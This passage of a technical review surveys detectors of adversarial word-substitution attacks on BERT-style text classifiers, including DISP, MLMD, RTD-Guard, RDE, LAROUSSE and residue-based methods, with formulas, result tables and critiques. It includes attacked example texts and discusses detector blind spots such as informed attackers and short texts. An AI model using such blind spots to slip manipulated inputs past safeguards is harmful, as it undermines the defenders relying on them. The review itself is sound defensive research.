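*Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) introduced DISP, the earliest detector to work on individual tokens. DISP uses a BERT model trained to mark each token as altered or unaltered. BERT computes a vector for each token that reflects its context, and a simple classifier labels the token based on that vector. A second BERT model then suggests a replacement for each marked token.

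DISP learns from examples of five kinds of alteration, sampled afresh in each round of training. Three add, remove or swap letters, so that "Old-form moviemaking at its best" ends in "beast" or "bets". The fourth replaces a word with a random one ("at its aggrandize"), and the fifth replaces it with one of the ten words whose vectors are closest to its own ("at its way"). In the results below, precision is the share of marked words that the attack had altered, and recall is the share of altered words that DISP marked.

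| Alteration | SST-2 precision | SST-2 recall | IMDb precision | IMDb recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added letter | 97% | 89% | 92% | 51% |
| Removed letter | 91% | 88% | 82% | 49% |
| Swapped letters | 96% | 87% | 89% | 50% |
| Random word | 84% | 65% | 52% | 39% |
| Word with a nearby vector | 48% | 55% | 20% | 21% |

The alteration in the last row is the most like a substitution attack, and DISP did worst on it. On IMDb, about four out of five words DISP marked had not been altered, and it missed about four out of five altered words. It still did better than a spelling checker, which had 0.6% precision and 14% recall on IMDb for the same kind of alteration.

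Text length probably explains much of the gap between the datasets. The paper reports an average of 262 words per IMDb review and 19 per SST-2 text, and in its examples an attack usually changes only one word. A detector that wrongly marked 1% of clean words would mark about 2.6 of them in an average review and 0.2 in an average SST-2 text. Recall also fell on IMDb, possibly because training on almost entirely unaltered words makes a model less likely to mark any.

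The attacks in these tests were mild. For each text, the program made 50 altered copies and kept one that changed the label or, if none did, the one that most reduced the classifier's confidence. BERT still labelled 86% of IMDb reviews correctly after the nearby-vector attack, compared with 94% of the clean ones, so most of the altered reviews were not adversarial in the strict sense. The table shows how well a trained model can find altered words, whether or not those words fooled the classifier.

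A detector trained on attacks may also learn patterns specific to those attacks instead of learning more generally which words fit their context. Zhou and colleagues trained DISP on IMDb and used it to protect an SST-2 classifier, which then labelled 80% of attacked texts correctly, compared with 81% when DISP was trained on SST-2 itself. The small difference is encouraging, but both datasets consist of film reviews, and the attacks used the same five kinds of alteration.

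Pre-trained masked language models offer a way to avoid training on attacks. In *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) hide each word of a text in turn and have RoBERTa fill the gap. They keep RoBERTa's three best suggestions, so a text of *n* words yields 3*n* variants, each with one word refilled. The victim classifier labels every variant, and the score is

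*S* = number of variants with the same label as the original text / 3*n*.

A clean text usually scores close to 1, because replacing one word with a plausible alternative rarely changes the label. An adversarial text tends to score lower. If 15 of a text's 60 variants changed the label, for example, its score would be 0.75. The detector, MLMD, flags any text that scores below a threshold. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest detection accuracy, so a defender still needs some adversarial texts to set it.

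The tests of MLMD used sets of 500 clean and 500 adversarial texts, so guessing would be right half of the time. With a BERT classifier of AG News, MLMD correctly identified 98.3% of texts as clean or adversarial when the attack was TextFooler, and 95.9% when it was PWWS. Accuracy was 95.0% for TextBugger and 93.8% for DeepWordBug, two attacks that work mainly through misspellings. SST-2 was harder, with accuracy against TextFooler ranging from 83.2% for an LSTM classifier to 90.1% for BERT. A better language model helped most on these short texts. For the BERT classifier, accuracy was 83.9% when BERT filled the gaps and 90.1% when RoBERTa did.

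Zhang and colleagues explain the results by supposing that clean texts occupy a region of normal language, that attacks push texts out of it, and that the masked language model's suggestions bring them back. One of their own experiments suggests that this explains only a small part of the results. They gave the classifier a mask marker in place of each hidden word, instead of a language model's suggestion. On AG News, across four classifiers and four attacks, detection accuracy fell by between 1 and 5 percentage points. With BERT as the classifier and TextFooler as the attack, it fell from 98.3% to 96.1%.

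Most of the signal therefore came from how easily the classifier's label changes when a word is removed. This is a property of the classifier's prediction, and it could occur even if every word fitted perfectly. The refilled words add some signal, but MLMD's high accuracy is much weaker evidence that substitutes look out of place than it first appears.

MLMD also needs many calls to the victim classifier. An IMDb review of median length (161 words) produces 483 variants. A detector that first identified the suspicious words could use far fewer calls.

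### RTD-Guard

*RTD-Guard*, from March 2026, finds suspicious words with a language model that learned to recognize replaced tokens. The model is ELECTRA, which its developers published in 2020, and its training involves two networks. The first, the generator, is a masked language model. The training program hides about 15% of the tokens in a passage, and the generator fills the gaps with plausible alternatives. The second network, the discriminator, reads the result and estimates for every token whether it is original or replaced. Its loss is

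*L* = −Σ ln (probability that the discriminator assigns to the right answer for token *i*),

averaged over many passages. If the generator happens to restore the original token, "original" is the right answer. The two networks train together, with most of the weight on the discriminator's loss.

A substitution attack does something similar to the generator, since both put new words into existing text. But the generator fills random positions with words that are likely there, while an attack usually chooses both the positions and the words for their effect on the classifier. The detector relies on the discriminator's skill carrying over from random replacements to chosen ones, without any further training. It works in four steps:

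1. The discriminator gives each token in the input *x* a probability of having been replaced.
2. RTD-Guard replaces the five tokens with the highest probabilities by a mask marker, which produces an edited text *x*ᵐ.
3. It runs the victim classifier on both texts. If *c* is the label that the classifier gives to *x*, the score is *S* = (confidence in *c* given *x* − confidence in *c* given *x*ᵐ)².
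4. It flags *x* as adversarial if *S* is greater than 0.09.

The threshold corresponds to a change in confidence of 0.3 in either direction, since *S* squares the change. If the classifier's confidence in its label rose from 0.6 to 0.95 after the masking, *S* would be 0.12 and RTD-Guard would flag the text. The method needs the classifier's confidence scores but no access to its internals.

One of the paper's examples is an AG News item about the Dutch cyclist Leontien Zijlaard-van Moorsel winning gold in the time trial at the Athens Olympics. BERT labelled it as sports with 0.99 confidence. The attack changed eleven words. "Winning the gold medal" became "won the gold decorating", "road cycling individual time trial" became "routing bicycles capita time experiments", and "Wednesday" became "Domingos". BERT then labelled the altered item as science and technology with 0.63 confidence.

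RTD-Guard masked "females" (originally "women"), "capita", "experiments", "Clinics" (originally "Centre") and most of "Domingos". BERT then labelled the text as sports again, with a confidence of 0.98. *S* compares BERT's confidence, before and after masking, in the label it gave the attacked text, which was science and technology. That confidence was 0.63 before masking and at most 0.02 afterwards, since the confidences for all labels add up to 1. *S* is therefore between (0.63 − 0.02)² = 0.37 and 0.63² = 0.40, about four times the threshold.

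Six of the eleven substitutes were still in the text, among them "decorating" and "bicycles", but BERT had returned to its original label. An attack that stops as soon as the label flips leaves the text just past the decision boundary, so removing some of the substitutes can restore the original label. This is probably also why five masks are enough for IMDb reviews, where TextFooler typically changes about ten words.

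RTD-Guard can also mask harmless tokens. In an item about the adoption of a Russian orphan, the attack changed "adopts" to "enact" and "Victoria" to "Clockwork". RTD-Guard masked part of "enact" and all of "Clockwork", but it also used two masks on the punctuation in "#39;", the remains of a badly converted apostrophe. BERT's confidence in the right label still returned to 0.99. According to the paper, the oddest tokens in clean texts tend to be names, rare terms and connecting words, which seldom decide the label. Masking them should therefore cause few false alarms, unlike masking the words that most influence the classifier.

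### How well RTD-Guard works

The tests used adversarial texts published by Yoo and colleagues, covering TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adjusted attacks on BERT with IMDb, AG News and Yelp. RTD-Guard had the best AUC, F1 and true positive rate in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and attack, counting one tie for the true positive rate. Yoo and colleagues' detector was ahead for TF-adjusted on IMDb. RTD-Guard's AUC ranged from 96.5% to 98.9%, and it caught at least 96.3% of adversarial texts at a 10% false positive rate.

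RTD-Guard's lead over the other detectors is less certain than the ranking suggests. For BAE on AG News, *RTD-Guard* reports a true positive rate of 89.6% for Yoo and colleagues' detector, but they had reported 96.6%. RTD-Guard scored 98.1%, so its lead shrinks from 8.5 points to 1.5 with their figure. Using their published figures would not change the winner in any of the 12 combinations. However, *RTD-Guard* gives no error margins, so it is hard to tell which of the small differences would hold up if the experiments were repeated.

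The results for BAE bear most directly on whether substitutes look out of place, because BAE's substitutes are plausible words from a masked language model. On IMDb, the paper's own test of GPT-2 perplexity gave an AUC of 65.0% for BAE, while RTD-Guard reached 98.1%. ELECTRA's discriminator was trained on replacements that also came from a masked language model, so it learned to detect the kind of substitute that perplexity detects poorly. It also uses the words on both sides of each token and scores every token separately, so a long text does not dilute the score of a single word.

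Besides masking the five suspicious tokens, the researchers tried deleting them, replacing them with a marker for unknown words, and using ELECTRA's generator to fill the gaps. On AG News, the AUC stayed between 96.3% and 98.4% for all four methods and all four attacks. Masking had the highest AUC against each attack, but the differences were small. The paper concludes that finding the right words matters more than how one removes them.

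The second half of that conclusion is well supported. The paper's ablations do not include masking five random words, a comparison needed to measure how much finding the right words contributes. The experiment with empty gaps in MLMD suggests that masking words without regard to how well they fit can still reveal a lot. But a single random mask in a long review will usually miss the swapped words, and in most comparisons the paper's detector beats one that masks the words with the most influence on the prediction. In the examples, many of the masks also fall on substitutes. This evidence makes it reasonable to think that the discriminator recognizes swapped words, but it does not show how much of the AUC that recognition accounts for.

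A larger discriminator helps somewhat. For BAE on AG News, the true positive rate was 90.9% with a 14-million-parameter ELECTRA model, 97.1% with 110 million parameters and 98.1% with 335 million. Most of the other gains were smaller, and on IMDb the middle model caught slightly more of BAE's texts than the largest one. Even the smallest model caught at least 90% of adversarial texts in every combination, so spotting replaced words does not seem to require a very large network.

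The tests leave out short texts. Five masks cover about 3% of a median IMDb review and 11% of a median AG News item, but nearly a third of a median SST-2 text. They would leave only two words of "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy". Masking most of a clean text could easily change the label the classifier gives it too, so RTD-Guard would probably need fewer masks for SST-2, where its false positive rate is unknown.

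*RTD-Guard* also reports no results for misspellings, paraphrased sentences, or informed attackers who choose substitutes that the discriminator accepts. The researchers acknowledge that the method depends on a discriminator for the language of the text and may fail on multilingual input. All the victim models were BERT classifiers, as in much of the earlier work. The discriminator's scores do not depend on the victim, so it should find the same suspicious words whichever classifier is attacked. But the detector also needs the victim's confidence to shift when those words are removed, and no published work has tested this for DISP, MLMD or RTD-Guard with a large language model as the classifier.

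## Where do adversarial texts lie in a classifier's internal representations?

A BERT classifier turns a text into a vector of 768 numbers, called the text's representation, and then computes the label from this vector alone. Training pushes the representations of texts with the same label together, so IMDb's training reviews form a positive cloud and a negative cloud, with the decision boundary between them. A successful attack moves a text across that boundary, but the text may land in the thinly populated space between the clouds instead of in the middle of the wrong one.

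A detector based on the classifier's internal representations does not depend on the substituted words being rare or surprising. FGWS and perplexity-based detection often miss the substitutes that BAE and TF-adjusted use, but these attacks must still move the text's representation across the classifier's decision boundary.

### Density and distance

A density-based detector starts by fitting a probability distribution to the representations of clean training texts, separately for each class. The usual choice is a Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. If class *k* has mean μₖ and covariance matrix Σₖ, the log-likelihood of a representation *z* with *D* numbers is

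ln p(*z* given *k*) = −½ *d*² − ½ ln det Σₖ − ½ *D* ln 2π, where *d*² = (*z* − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (*z* − μₖ).

Here *d* is the Mahalanobis distance between *z* and the class mean. The covariance matrix describes how much each number varies within the class and which numbers vary together. Its inverse gives more weight to deviations in directions where the class varies little. The other terms are constant within a class, so the least likely texts are those with the largest *d*.

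Suppose a representation had only two numbers, and a class had its mean at (0, 0), a variance of 4 in the first number, a variance of 0.25 in the second and no correlation between them. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean, but (2, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2²/4 = 1, while (0, 2) has 2²/0.25 = 16. If the class is modeled as a Gaussian, the density at (0, 2) is about 1/1,800 of the density at (2, 0).

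The defender does not know the correct label of an incoming text, so the detector compares the text with the class that the classifier assigned to it. If an attack has made the classifier label a negative review as positive, the detector measures the review's distance from the positive training reviews. It flags the text if its likelihood under the assigned class is below a threshold.

Yoo and colleagues took this plain Gaussian method from an image detector, which also trained a second model on adversarial examples to interpret the scores. They left out the second model because they assume that the defender has no adversarial texts. On IMDb reviews with BERT, the plain Gaussian reached AUCs between 92.4% and 95.3% for the four attacks. On Yelp, its AUC was only about 67% with BERT, but about 95% with RoBERTa. The difference between film and restaurant reviews seems too small to explain BERT's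 lower AUC on Yelp, and RoBERTa's high AUC there suggests a problem with the Gaussian fit for BERT.

### Why the plain Gaussian is unreliable

A covariance matrix for 768 dimensions has 295,296 distinct entries, and Yoo and colleagues estimated theirs from 8,000 training texts. The difficulty is clearest when one writes the squared distance as a sum over 768 perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors of the matrix:

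*d*² = Σ (deviation of *z* from the mean along direction *i*)² / λᵢ,

where the eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance of the class along that direction. In BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, the smallest eigenvalues were around 10⁻¹². Along such a direction, a deviation of one millionth adds 1 to the squared distance, and a deviation of one thousandth adds a million. Differences that hardly affect the label can therefore swamp the ones that do.

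Yoo and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the harm. Under this bound, an error of about a thousandth in the estimated mean could grow to the order of 10⁹. The bound is very pessimistic, because a sample mean is precise along a direction in which the data barely vary. The tiny variances are probably a larger problem than the error in the mean, because they are hard to estimate and inverting them magnifies rounding errors.

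Outliers are another problem, because even one can hide an attack. When the researchers plotted the representations in two dimensions, some training texts lay far from their own class, and the distributions had thicker tails than a Gaussian. For example, the six values −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 10 have a mean of 1.7 and a variance of 17.2, so a suspect value of 4 has a squared distance from the mean, divided by the variance, of only 0.3. Without the 10, the mean is 0, the variance is 0.625 and the same measure is 25.6.

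### Robust density estimation

Yoo and colleagues' own detector, robust density estimation or RDE, has a remedy for each problem:

1. It computes the representations of 8,000 training texts and reduces them to 100 dimensions with kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA). Ordinary PCA finds the straight directions along which the data vary most. The kernel version first maps the data into a much larger space, where similarity between two vectors falls off with the distance between them, and so it can also follow curved patterns. Both versions discard the directions with almost no variance.
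2. For each class, it looks for the subset of texts whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, and calculates the mean and covariance from that subset alone. This is the Minimum Covariance Determinant (MCD) method.
3. It reduces each incoming text to the same 100 dimensions and computes its likelihood under the class that the classifier chose. A low likelihood means a suspicious text.

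The determinant measures the volume of the ellipsoid of a Gaussian fitted to the data, so MCD finds the most compact part of each cloud. For the six values above, a subset of five would leave out the 10. For a class with *N* texts in *P* dimensions, the default subset contains (*N* + *P* + 1)/(2*N*) of the texts. With 4,000 texts and 100 dimensions, that is 51%, so nearly half of the training texts don't influence the fit. Checking every subset would take far too long, so the program uses an approximate search. Fitting the whole detector takes about 25 seconds.

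RDE needs access to the classifier's internals and to clean training texts but, unlike DISP and FGWS, no adversarial texts. These are the AUCs for attacks on BERT:

| Dataset and attack | FGWS | Plain Gaussian | Kernel PCA without MCD | RDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, TextFooler | 87.1% | 94.5% | 96.8% | 97.7% |
| IMDb, BAE | 70.9% | 93.7% | 95.8% | 96.9% |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 87.0% | 66.5% | not reported | 96.4% |
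| Yelp, BAE | 70.3% | 67.5% | not reported | 96.2% |
| AG News, TextFooler | 84.2% | 93.5% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| AG News, BAE | 71.3% | 92.8% | 96.2% | 96.9% |
| SST-2, TextFooler | 73.6% | 79.8% | 86.3% | 87.7% |
| SST-2, BAE | 60.3% | 76.8% | 80.6% | 81.0% |

Yoo and colleagues tested 30 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier, using BERT and RoBERTa as the classifiers. RDE had a higher AUC than perplexity, FGWS and the plain Gaussian in 29 of them. The exception was PWWS against BERT on SST-2, where FGWS scored 86.7% and RDE 86.6%. All the attacks were static, meaning they did not take the detector into account, and RDE performs somewhat worse against attackers who do.

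The improvement over the plain Gaussian is larger when measured by missed detections than by AUC. For TextFooler on AG News, the AUC rose by 3.4 points, while the share of adversarial texts that went undetected at a 10% false positive rate fell from 22.2% to 4.2%. Kernel PCA accounts for most of the gain. MCD usually adds a little more, though on AG News it slightly lowered the AUC against TextFooler and PWWS.

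Ordinary PCA helped less than kernel PCA. For TextFooler attacks on IMDb, without MCD, the true positive rate was 86.3% with the plain Gaussian, 89.5% after ordinary PCA and 96.3% after kernel PCA. Removing the nearly flat directions therefore explains only part of the benefit, and the curved patterns that the kernel captures explain more of it.

On the longer datasets, RDE detects BAE's texts only slightly less well than TextFooler's, whereas FGWS's AUC falls by 13 to 17 points. RDE also detects misspelling attacks well, with an AUC of about 91% to 93% on IMDb and AG News. Detectors that use representations can therefore catch attacks that detectors based on word frequency and perplexity miss.

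FGWS still caught more of PWWS's texts in five combinations at the 10% false positive rate. Both programs use WordNet, which probably makes PWWS's substitutions easy for FGWS to undo.

### Depth instead of density

A detector can measure how far a text lies from the centre of a class without fitting a Gaussian. Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, do so with halfspace-mass depth. Their detector, LAROUSSE, cuts the space of representations in two at random, many times over, and records what share of a class's training texts lies on the same side of each cut as the incoming text. The depth is the average share:

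*D*(*z*) = (1/*K*) × Σ (share of training texts on the same side of cut *j* as *z*), summed over *K* cuts.

If a plane divides the cloud of training texts in two, a text in the middle of the cloud is usually on the side with most of them, while a text at the edge is often on the emptier side. LAROUSSE flags a text if its depth (how central it is) in the class the classifier chose is too low.

To make each cut, the program picks a random direction, projects 32 randomly chosen training texts onto it and cuts at a random point in the middle half of their range. Suppose there were only five training texts, projected to −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The cut would then lie between −1 and 1. A text at 0 always shares its side with three of the five, so its depth is 0.6. A text at 2 shares its side with three when the cut is below 0 and two when it is above, so its depth is 0.5 on average. A text at 200 would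 have the same depth. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, depth stops changing once a text is beyond all the cuts, so a huge deviation along one direction can't dominate the score. LAROUSSE uses 10,000 cuts and doesn't need to invert a covariance matrix.

Colombo and colleagues tested it on their own benchmark, STAKEOUT, which covers BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on IMDb, AG News and SST-2. They added five attacks to the four that Yoo and colleagues used, including three that work mainly through misspellings. One of the added attacks, a genetic algorithm, failed on IMDb. The table gives averages over datasets and attacks, with false positive rates for thresholds that catch 90% of adversarial texts. Logits are the numbers, one per label, that the classifier calculates from the representation and converts into confidences.

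| Detector and input | BERT, AUC | BERT, false positives | RoBERTa, AUC | RoBERTa, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 likelihood of the text | 76.1% | 58.4% | 77.7% | 56.0% |
| Mahalanobis, representation | 88.8% | 49.7% | 89.9% | 44.1% |
| Mahalanobis, logits | 90.1% | 32.3% | 90.0% | 31.9% |
| Halfspace mass, representation | 92.0% | 32.1% | 93.4% | 29.0% |
| Halfspace mass, logits | 91.9% | 35.8% | 92.8% | 32.1% |

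LAROUSSE, the version of halfspace mass that uses the representation, has the best averages, but its lead over Mahalanobis distance depends on the input. On logits, Mahalanobis distance has almost the same false positive rate for BERT, and on AG News it does better than LAROUSSE, with an AUC of 94.8% against 92.8%. The Mahalanobis baseline also appears to be the plain Gaussian version, since the paper doesn't describe the kernel PCA or MCD that RDE uses, so we can't tell from these results whether LAROUSSE is better than RDE.

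These results make detection look harder than Yoo and colleagues' results did. When set to catch 90% of attacks on BERT, LAROUSSE wrongly flagged almost a third of clean texts on average. The rate ranged from 7.9% for the TF-adjusted attack to 68.9% for an attack that imitates typing errors.

Colombo and colleagues' two conclusions about which attacks are easy to detect don't fit their own figures well. They say that efficient attacks are easier to detect, and TextFooler, which succeeds often, does have a fairly low false positive rate of 18.3% for BERT. But the easiest attack to detect was TF-adjusted, which fooled BERT on only 11% of IMDb reviews in Yoo and colleagues' experiments. Colombo and colleagues also say that word attacks are harder to detect than character attacks, but the false positive rates they list for LAROUSSE with BERT average 31% for the six word attacks and 50% for the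 three character attacks.

TF-adjusted may be easy to detect because its changes are so strictly limited that it can probably only fool the classifier on texts that were already close to the decision boundary. Those texts would have had unusual representations before the attack, and a small push over the boundary would leave them in the sparse region between the classes.

The results for logits also suggest that adversarial texts lie near the decision boundary. A classifier of IMDb reviews has just two logits. Halfspace mass computed from them had an average AUC of 96.7%, compared with 96.6% when computed from the full 768-dimensional representation. With two labels, the classifier's confidence depends only on the difference between the logits, so the detector may be using something close to the classifier's uncertainty. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes tends to leave the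 classifier unsure, and a detector can use this without any other information about where the text lies.

### Residue in the middle components

In *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection*, Raina and Gales (2022) assume that a well-trained classifier compresses the information it needs to choose a label into a few principal components, the directions along which representations vary most. An attack has to change these components to change the label, but because it replaces whole words, it also disturbs components that the classifier makes little use of. Raina and Gales call this by-product residue and look for it as a trace of an attack. They expect it mainly in the middle components, because the classifier removes almost all variation from the last ones.

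Their detector is a linear classifier,

P(adversarial given *z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *z* + *b*))),

whose weights *w* and constant *b* make 769 numbers in all. It learns them from the clean training texts and an attacked copy of each, so it needs many more adversarial texts than FGWS and cannot be used by a defender who has none. The tests covered four classification tasks and one in which a model grades transcripts from a spoken English test. Raina and Gales compared the detector with FGWS, perplexity and two methods from image research, Mahalanobis distance and the model's uncertainty. They report the best F1 that each could reach:

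| Task | Residue | FGWS | Mahalanobis | Uncertainty | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 91% | 87% | 77% | 75% | 68% |
| Emotions on Twitter | 84% | 76% | 77% | 78% | 67% |
| AG News | 95% | 89% | 78% | 75% | 69% |
| DBpedia (14 topics) | 80% | 82% | 78% | 90% | 67% |
| Spoken English grades | 99% | 91% | 75% | 81% | 68% |

With equal numbers of clean and attacked texts, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 67%. Compared with that baseline, perplexity was almost useless, and Mahalanobis distance was only moderately better. Raina and Gales conclude that detectors designed for images do not transfer well to text. On DBpedia, however, uncertainty beat every other method.

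This seems to conflict with Yoo and colleagues' finding that the plain Gaussian usually beats FGWS, but much of the conflict disappears when the attack and metric are the same. Raina and Gales used PWWS for all four classification tasks and measured F1. When Yoo and colleagues tested PWWS against BERT, FGWS also beat the plain Gaussian on F1, by 89.0% to 81.5% on IMDb and by 90.6% to 78.0% on AG News. It is fairer to conclude that an unmodified image detector does poorly against PWWS. Yoo and colleagues' modifications raised the F1 to 88.8% on IMDb and 89.3% on AG News.

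The attacks in the residue experiments also replaced unusually many words, up to 25 in an IMDb review and up to 40 in an AG News item, which has a median length of 44 words. An attack that continues to a fixed number of replacements can move a text well past the decision boundary, where distance and uncertainty are less informative. Replacing most of the words in a news item also makes the attack easier for a trained detector to catch, whether or not the label changes. In the spoken English task, the attack appended the same three words to every transcript, so the detector may have reached 99% by learning little more than those words.

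One result suggests that the detector learned something more general. After training on word replacements in the Twitter data, it reached an F1 of 81% on an attack that appends three words, compared with 84% on replacements.

To locate the residue, the researchers kept only five consecutive components of the Twitter representations at a time and retrained the detector. The first components were best for classifying emotions, while those from about the fifth to the tenth were best for detecting attacks. There are several hundred components, so even the tenth is near the start rather than in the middle. The classifier distinguishes six emotions, so the useful residue appears to begin roughly where the information about the labels ends.

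Raina and Gales attribute the residue to text changing in whole words. They tested this with an artificial attack that shifts the word vectors inside the classifier by small amounts, which no real attacker could do by submitting text. This attack fooled the Twitter classifier 73% of the time, compared with 77% for word replacement, but moved the input vectors only about a tenth as far. The average component then shifted by 0.7 standard deviations instead of 1.2, and the residue detector did worse than the image methods. When the shifts were three times as large, Mahalanobis distance reached an F1 of 85%, compared with 77% against word replacement.

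Images showed the same pattern. The residue detector did worst on ordinary photographs, where an attack can change each pixel slightly, and best on photographs with only four possible pixel values, where changes have to be coarse. So an attack seems to leave more detectable traces when it can only make large changes, as in text.

### Which directions carry the signal?

Mahalanobis distance gives the greatest weight to the directions with the least variance. Yoo and colleagues improved detection by discarding most of these directions, and Raina and Gales found their best signal among the high-variance ones. On text, then, the low-variance directions seem to add more noise than information. Earlier work on images, which Raina and Gales review, had found the clearest differences in those low-variance directions.

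The studies disagree more about the leading components. If attacks mainly leave texts near the decision boundary, the components that determine the label should be enough to detect them. They nearly were when Colombo and colleagues used only the two logits on IMDb, but the residue detector did best with components that the classifier barely needs. Differences between the studies' attacks could explain this. A detector could recognize texts from attacks that stop at the boundary by the classifier's uncertainty, and texts from attacks that keep replacing words by the side effects of so many changes. Running both kinds of detector on the same texts, with the number of replacements held equal, would test that explanation.

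### Neighbours and local dimension

Other detectors compare a text with its nearest neighbours instead of with a whole class. In *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations* (Liu, Dras and Zhang, 2022), one of the two detectors measures local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, which describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows as one moves away from a point. If *F*(*r*) is the share of texts within distance *r*, then

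LID = *r* × *F′*(*r*) / *F*(*r*).

In a space evenly filled with points, *F*(*r*) is proportional to *r* raised to the number of dimensions, and the formula returns that number. With *k* neighbours at distances *r*₁ to *r*ₖ, from nearest to farthest, the estimate is

LID ≈ −1 / (average of ln(*r*ᵢ/*r*ₖ)).

A text with neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 has a LID of 1.4, while one with neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 has a LID of 7.1. A text inside a cluster tends to have a low LID because some of its neighbours are much closer than others, whereas a text off to one side has a high LID because it is about equally far from all of them. LID measures the pattern of distances rather than the density, since multiplying every distance by 100 leaves the estimate unchanged. Liu and colleagues' explanation that a low LID is a sign of compact neighbours is therefore only loosely true.

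The method came from image research. Liu and colleagues adapted it to BERT by calculating a text's LID at each of the model's twelve layers. They used the vector of the first token, which BERT classifiers use to summarize a text. A second classifier learns to separate clean from adversarial texts by these twelve values.

The other detector, the multi-distance representation ensemble (MDRE), makes a simpler assumption, that an adversarial text is farther from the nearest training text with the same predicted label than its original was from its own nearest neighbour. Because distances between representations do not always match differences in meaning, MDRE measures the distance to the nearest neighbour under several language models and trains a classifier on these distances. Like the LID detector, it needs examples of attacks for training. Liu and colleagues trained on 80% of their clean and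 adversarial texts and tested on the remaining 20%.

The experiments covered IMDb and MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The attacks on BERT were misspellings, a faster version of the genetic attack, and paraphrases made by translating a text into other languages and back. On IMDb, these attacks produced 12,299, 9,627 and 6,315 adversarial texts, respectively. Liu and colleagues report that both detectors did better than DISP, FGWS and a language model against the genetic attack and the paraphrases on both datasets, and against misspellings on IMDb. The paraphrases are a useful addition because they change whole sentences, while FGWS was designed only for changes to single words.

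Liu's (2022) master's thesis, *Detecting adversarial examples of text*, preceded the paper and had already combined representations from several language models. Liu claimed the best results for misspellings on MultiNLI too, but the paper does not repeat that claim.

Liu and colleagues use all twelve layers, while RDE and LAROUSSE each use only one. Colombo and colleagues measured how far, on average, the clean representations at each layer would have to move for their distribution to match the adversarial one. The distance was greater in the last layers than in the first, and the best layer varied between datasets. The increase makes sense if an attack changes only a few words and the classifier gradually turns that change into a different label. However, the distance also depends on the scale of the vectors, which can vary between layers, so a larger distance is not necessarily easier to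 detect. Colombo and colleagues suggest combining layers.

*Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) studied prompts to large language models. It treated each word of a prompt as a point in RoBERTa's representation space, calculated the point's LID from its neighbours within the prompt, and averaged the values. Harmless and adversarial prompts had similar distances between neighbouring words, and the paper calls word-level LID ineffective for detection. A single dimension estimated for all the words in a prompt together also helped little.

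This result doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, who compared whole texts with one another at every layer of the classifier under attack. The 2025 study measured distances between words within a prompt, using a model that the attacker was not trying to fool. Its result does show that a geometric measure can fail when applied to a different unit of text. The study also examines a version of LID for entire prompts.

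### Attacks, or any unusual text?

These measures pick out texts that differ from the training data, whether or not an attack caused the difference. Researchers also use Mahalanobis distance to find texts from a different source than the training data, which Colombo and colleagues describe as very similar to detecting adversarial texts. A sincere concert review could lie far from every film review in the training data and be mistaken for an attack. Such cases are rare in these experiments because the clean texts came from the same datasets as the training texts.

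Clean texts vary even within one dataset. Colombo and colleagues repeated their tests with different random selections of clean IMDb reviews, and for two attacks the false positive rate changed by more than 30 percentage points. Some false positives are probably texts that the classifier mislabelled. BERT mislabels 8.1% of clean IMDb reviews, and a negative review labelled positive would be just as out of place among positive reviews as an adversarial one. If a detector flagged all of these, they would make up most of a 10% false positive rate. Yoo and colleagues report how many clean texts RDE flags, but not how many of those the classifier had mislabelled.

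Failed attacks alter a text without changing its label, so they help separate the effect of editing from that of changing the label. When Yoo and colleagues counted failed attacks as adversarial, RDE's AUC fell sharply for BAE and TF-adjusted, the two attacks that fail most often. By contrast, the words TextFooler substituted were equally rare whether or not the attack succeeded. Low density therefore seems to depend more on the changed label than on the editing. The comparison is imperfect because some failed attempts were almost identical to the original texts, leaving little to detect.

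## Does a classifier react differently to an adversarial text when its words are changed?

Most attacks stop as soon as the label changes, so the texts they produce should lie just past the decision boundary, and the wrong label should depend on the few replaced words. If so, removing those words will change the classifier's output much more than a similar edit to a clean text would. Three AG News items in *RTD-Guard* fit this description. BERT labelled the clean versions correctly with a confidence of 0.97 or 0.99, and the attacked versions incorrectly with confidences of 0.54, 0.63 and 0.72.

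The hypothesis combines the claims that adversarial texts are close to the boundary and that they depend on a few words, but one could be true without the other. An attack that kept replacing words after the label changed might produce a text that is far past the boundary but still returns to its correct label when one of the substitutes is removed.

### Removing one word at a time

Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, measure the effect of each word with a score called word-level differential reaction, or WDR. If *c* is the label that the classifier gives to the full text, the score of a word *w* is

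WDR(*w*) = logit of *c* without *w* − highest logit of any other label without *w*.

To remove a word, the program puts a marker for an unknown word in its place. The score is the lead that label *c* keeps after the removal, and a negative score means that the classifier has changed its label. The paper gives the logits for a hostile film review and an attacked copy, in which "worst" has become "tough" and "sick" has become "silly":

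| Review | Word removed | Lead of the full text's label | Positive logit | Negative logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, labelled negative | none | 6.89 | −3.46 | 3.44 |
| | absolutely | 6.86 | −3.45 | 3.40 |
| | sick | 6.76 | −3.42 | 3.34 |
| | worst | 3.43 | −1.75 | 1.68 |
| Attacked, labelled positive | none | 4.02 | 2.17 | −1.85 |
| | absolutely | 0.79 | 0.48 | −0.31 |
| | silly | −2.75 | −1.37 | 1.38 |
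| | tough | −3.64 | −1.50 | 2.14 |

Removing either substitute restores the correct label, so the attack needs both. In the clean review, the label survives even the loss of "worst".

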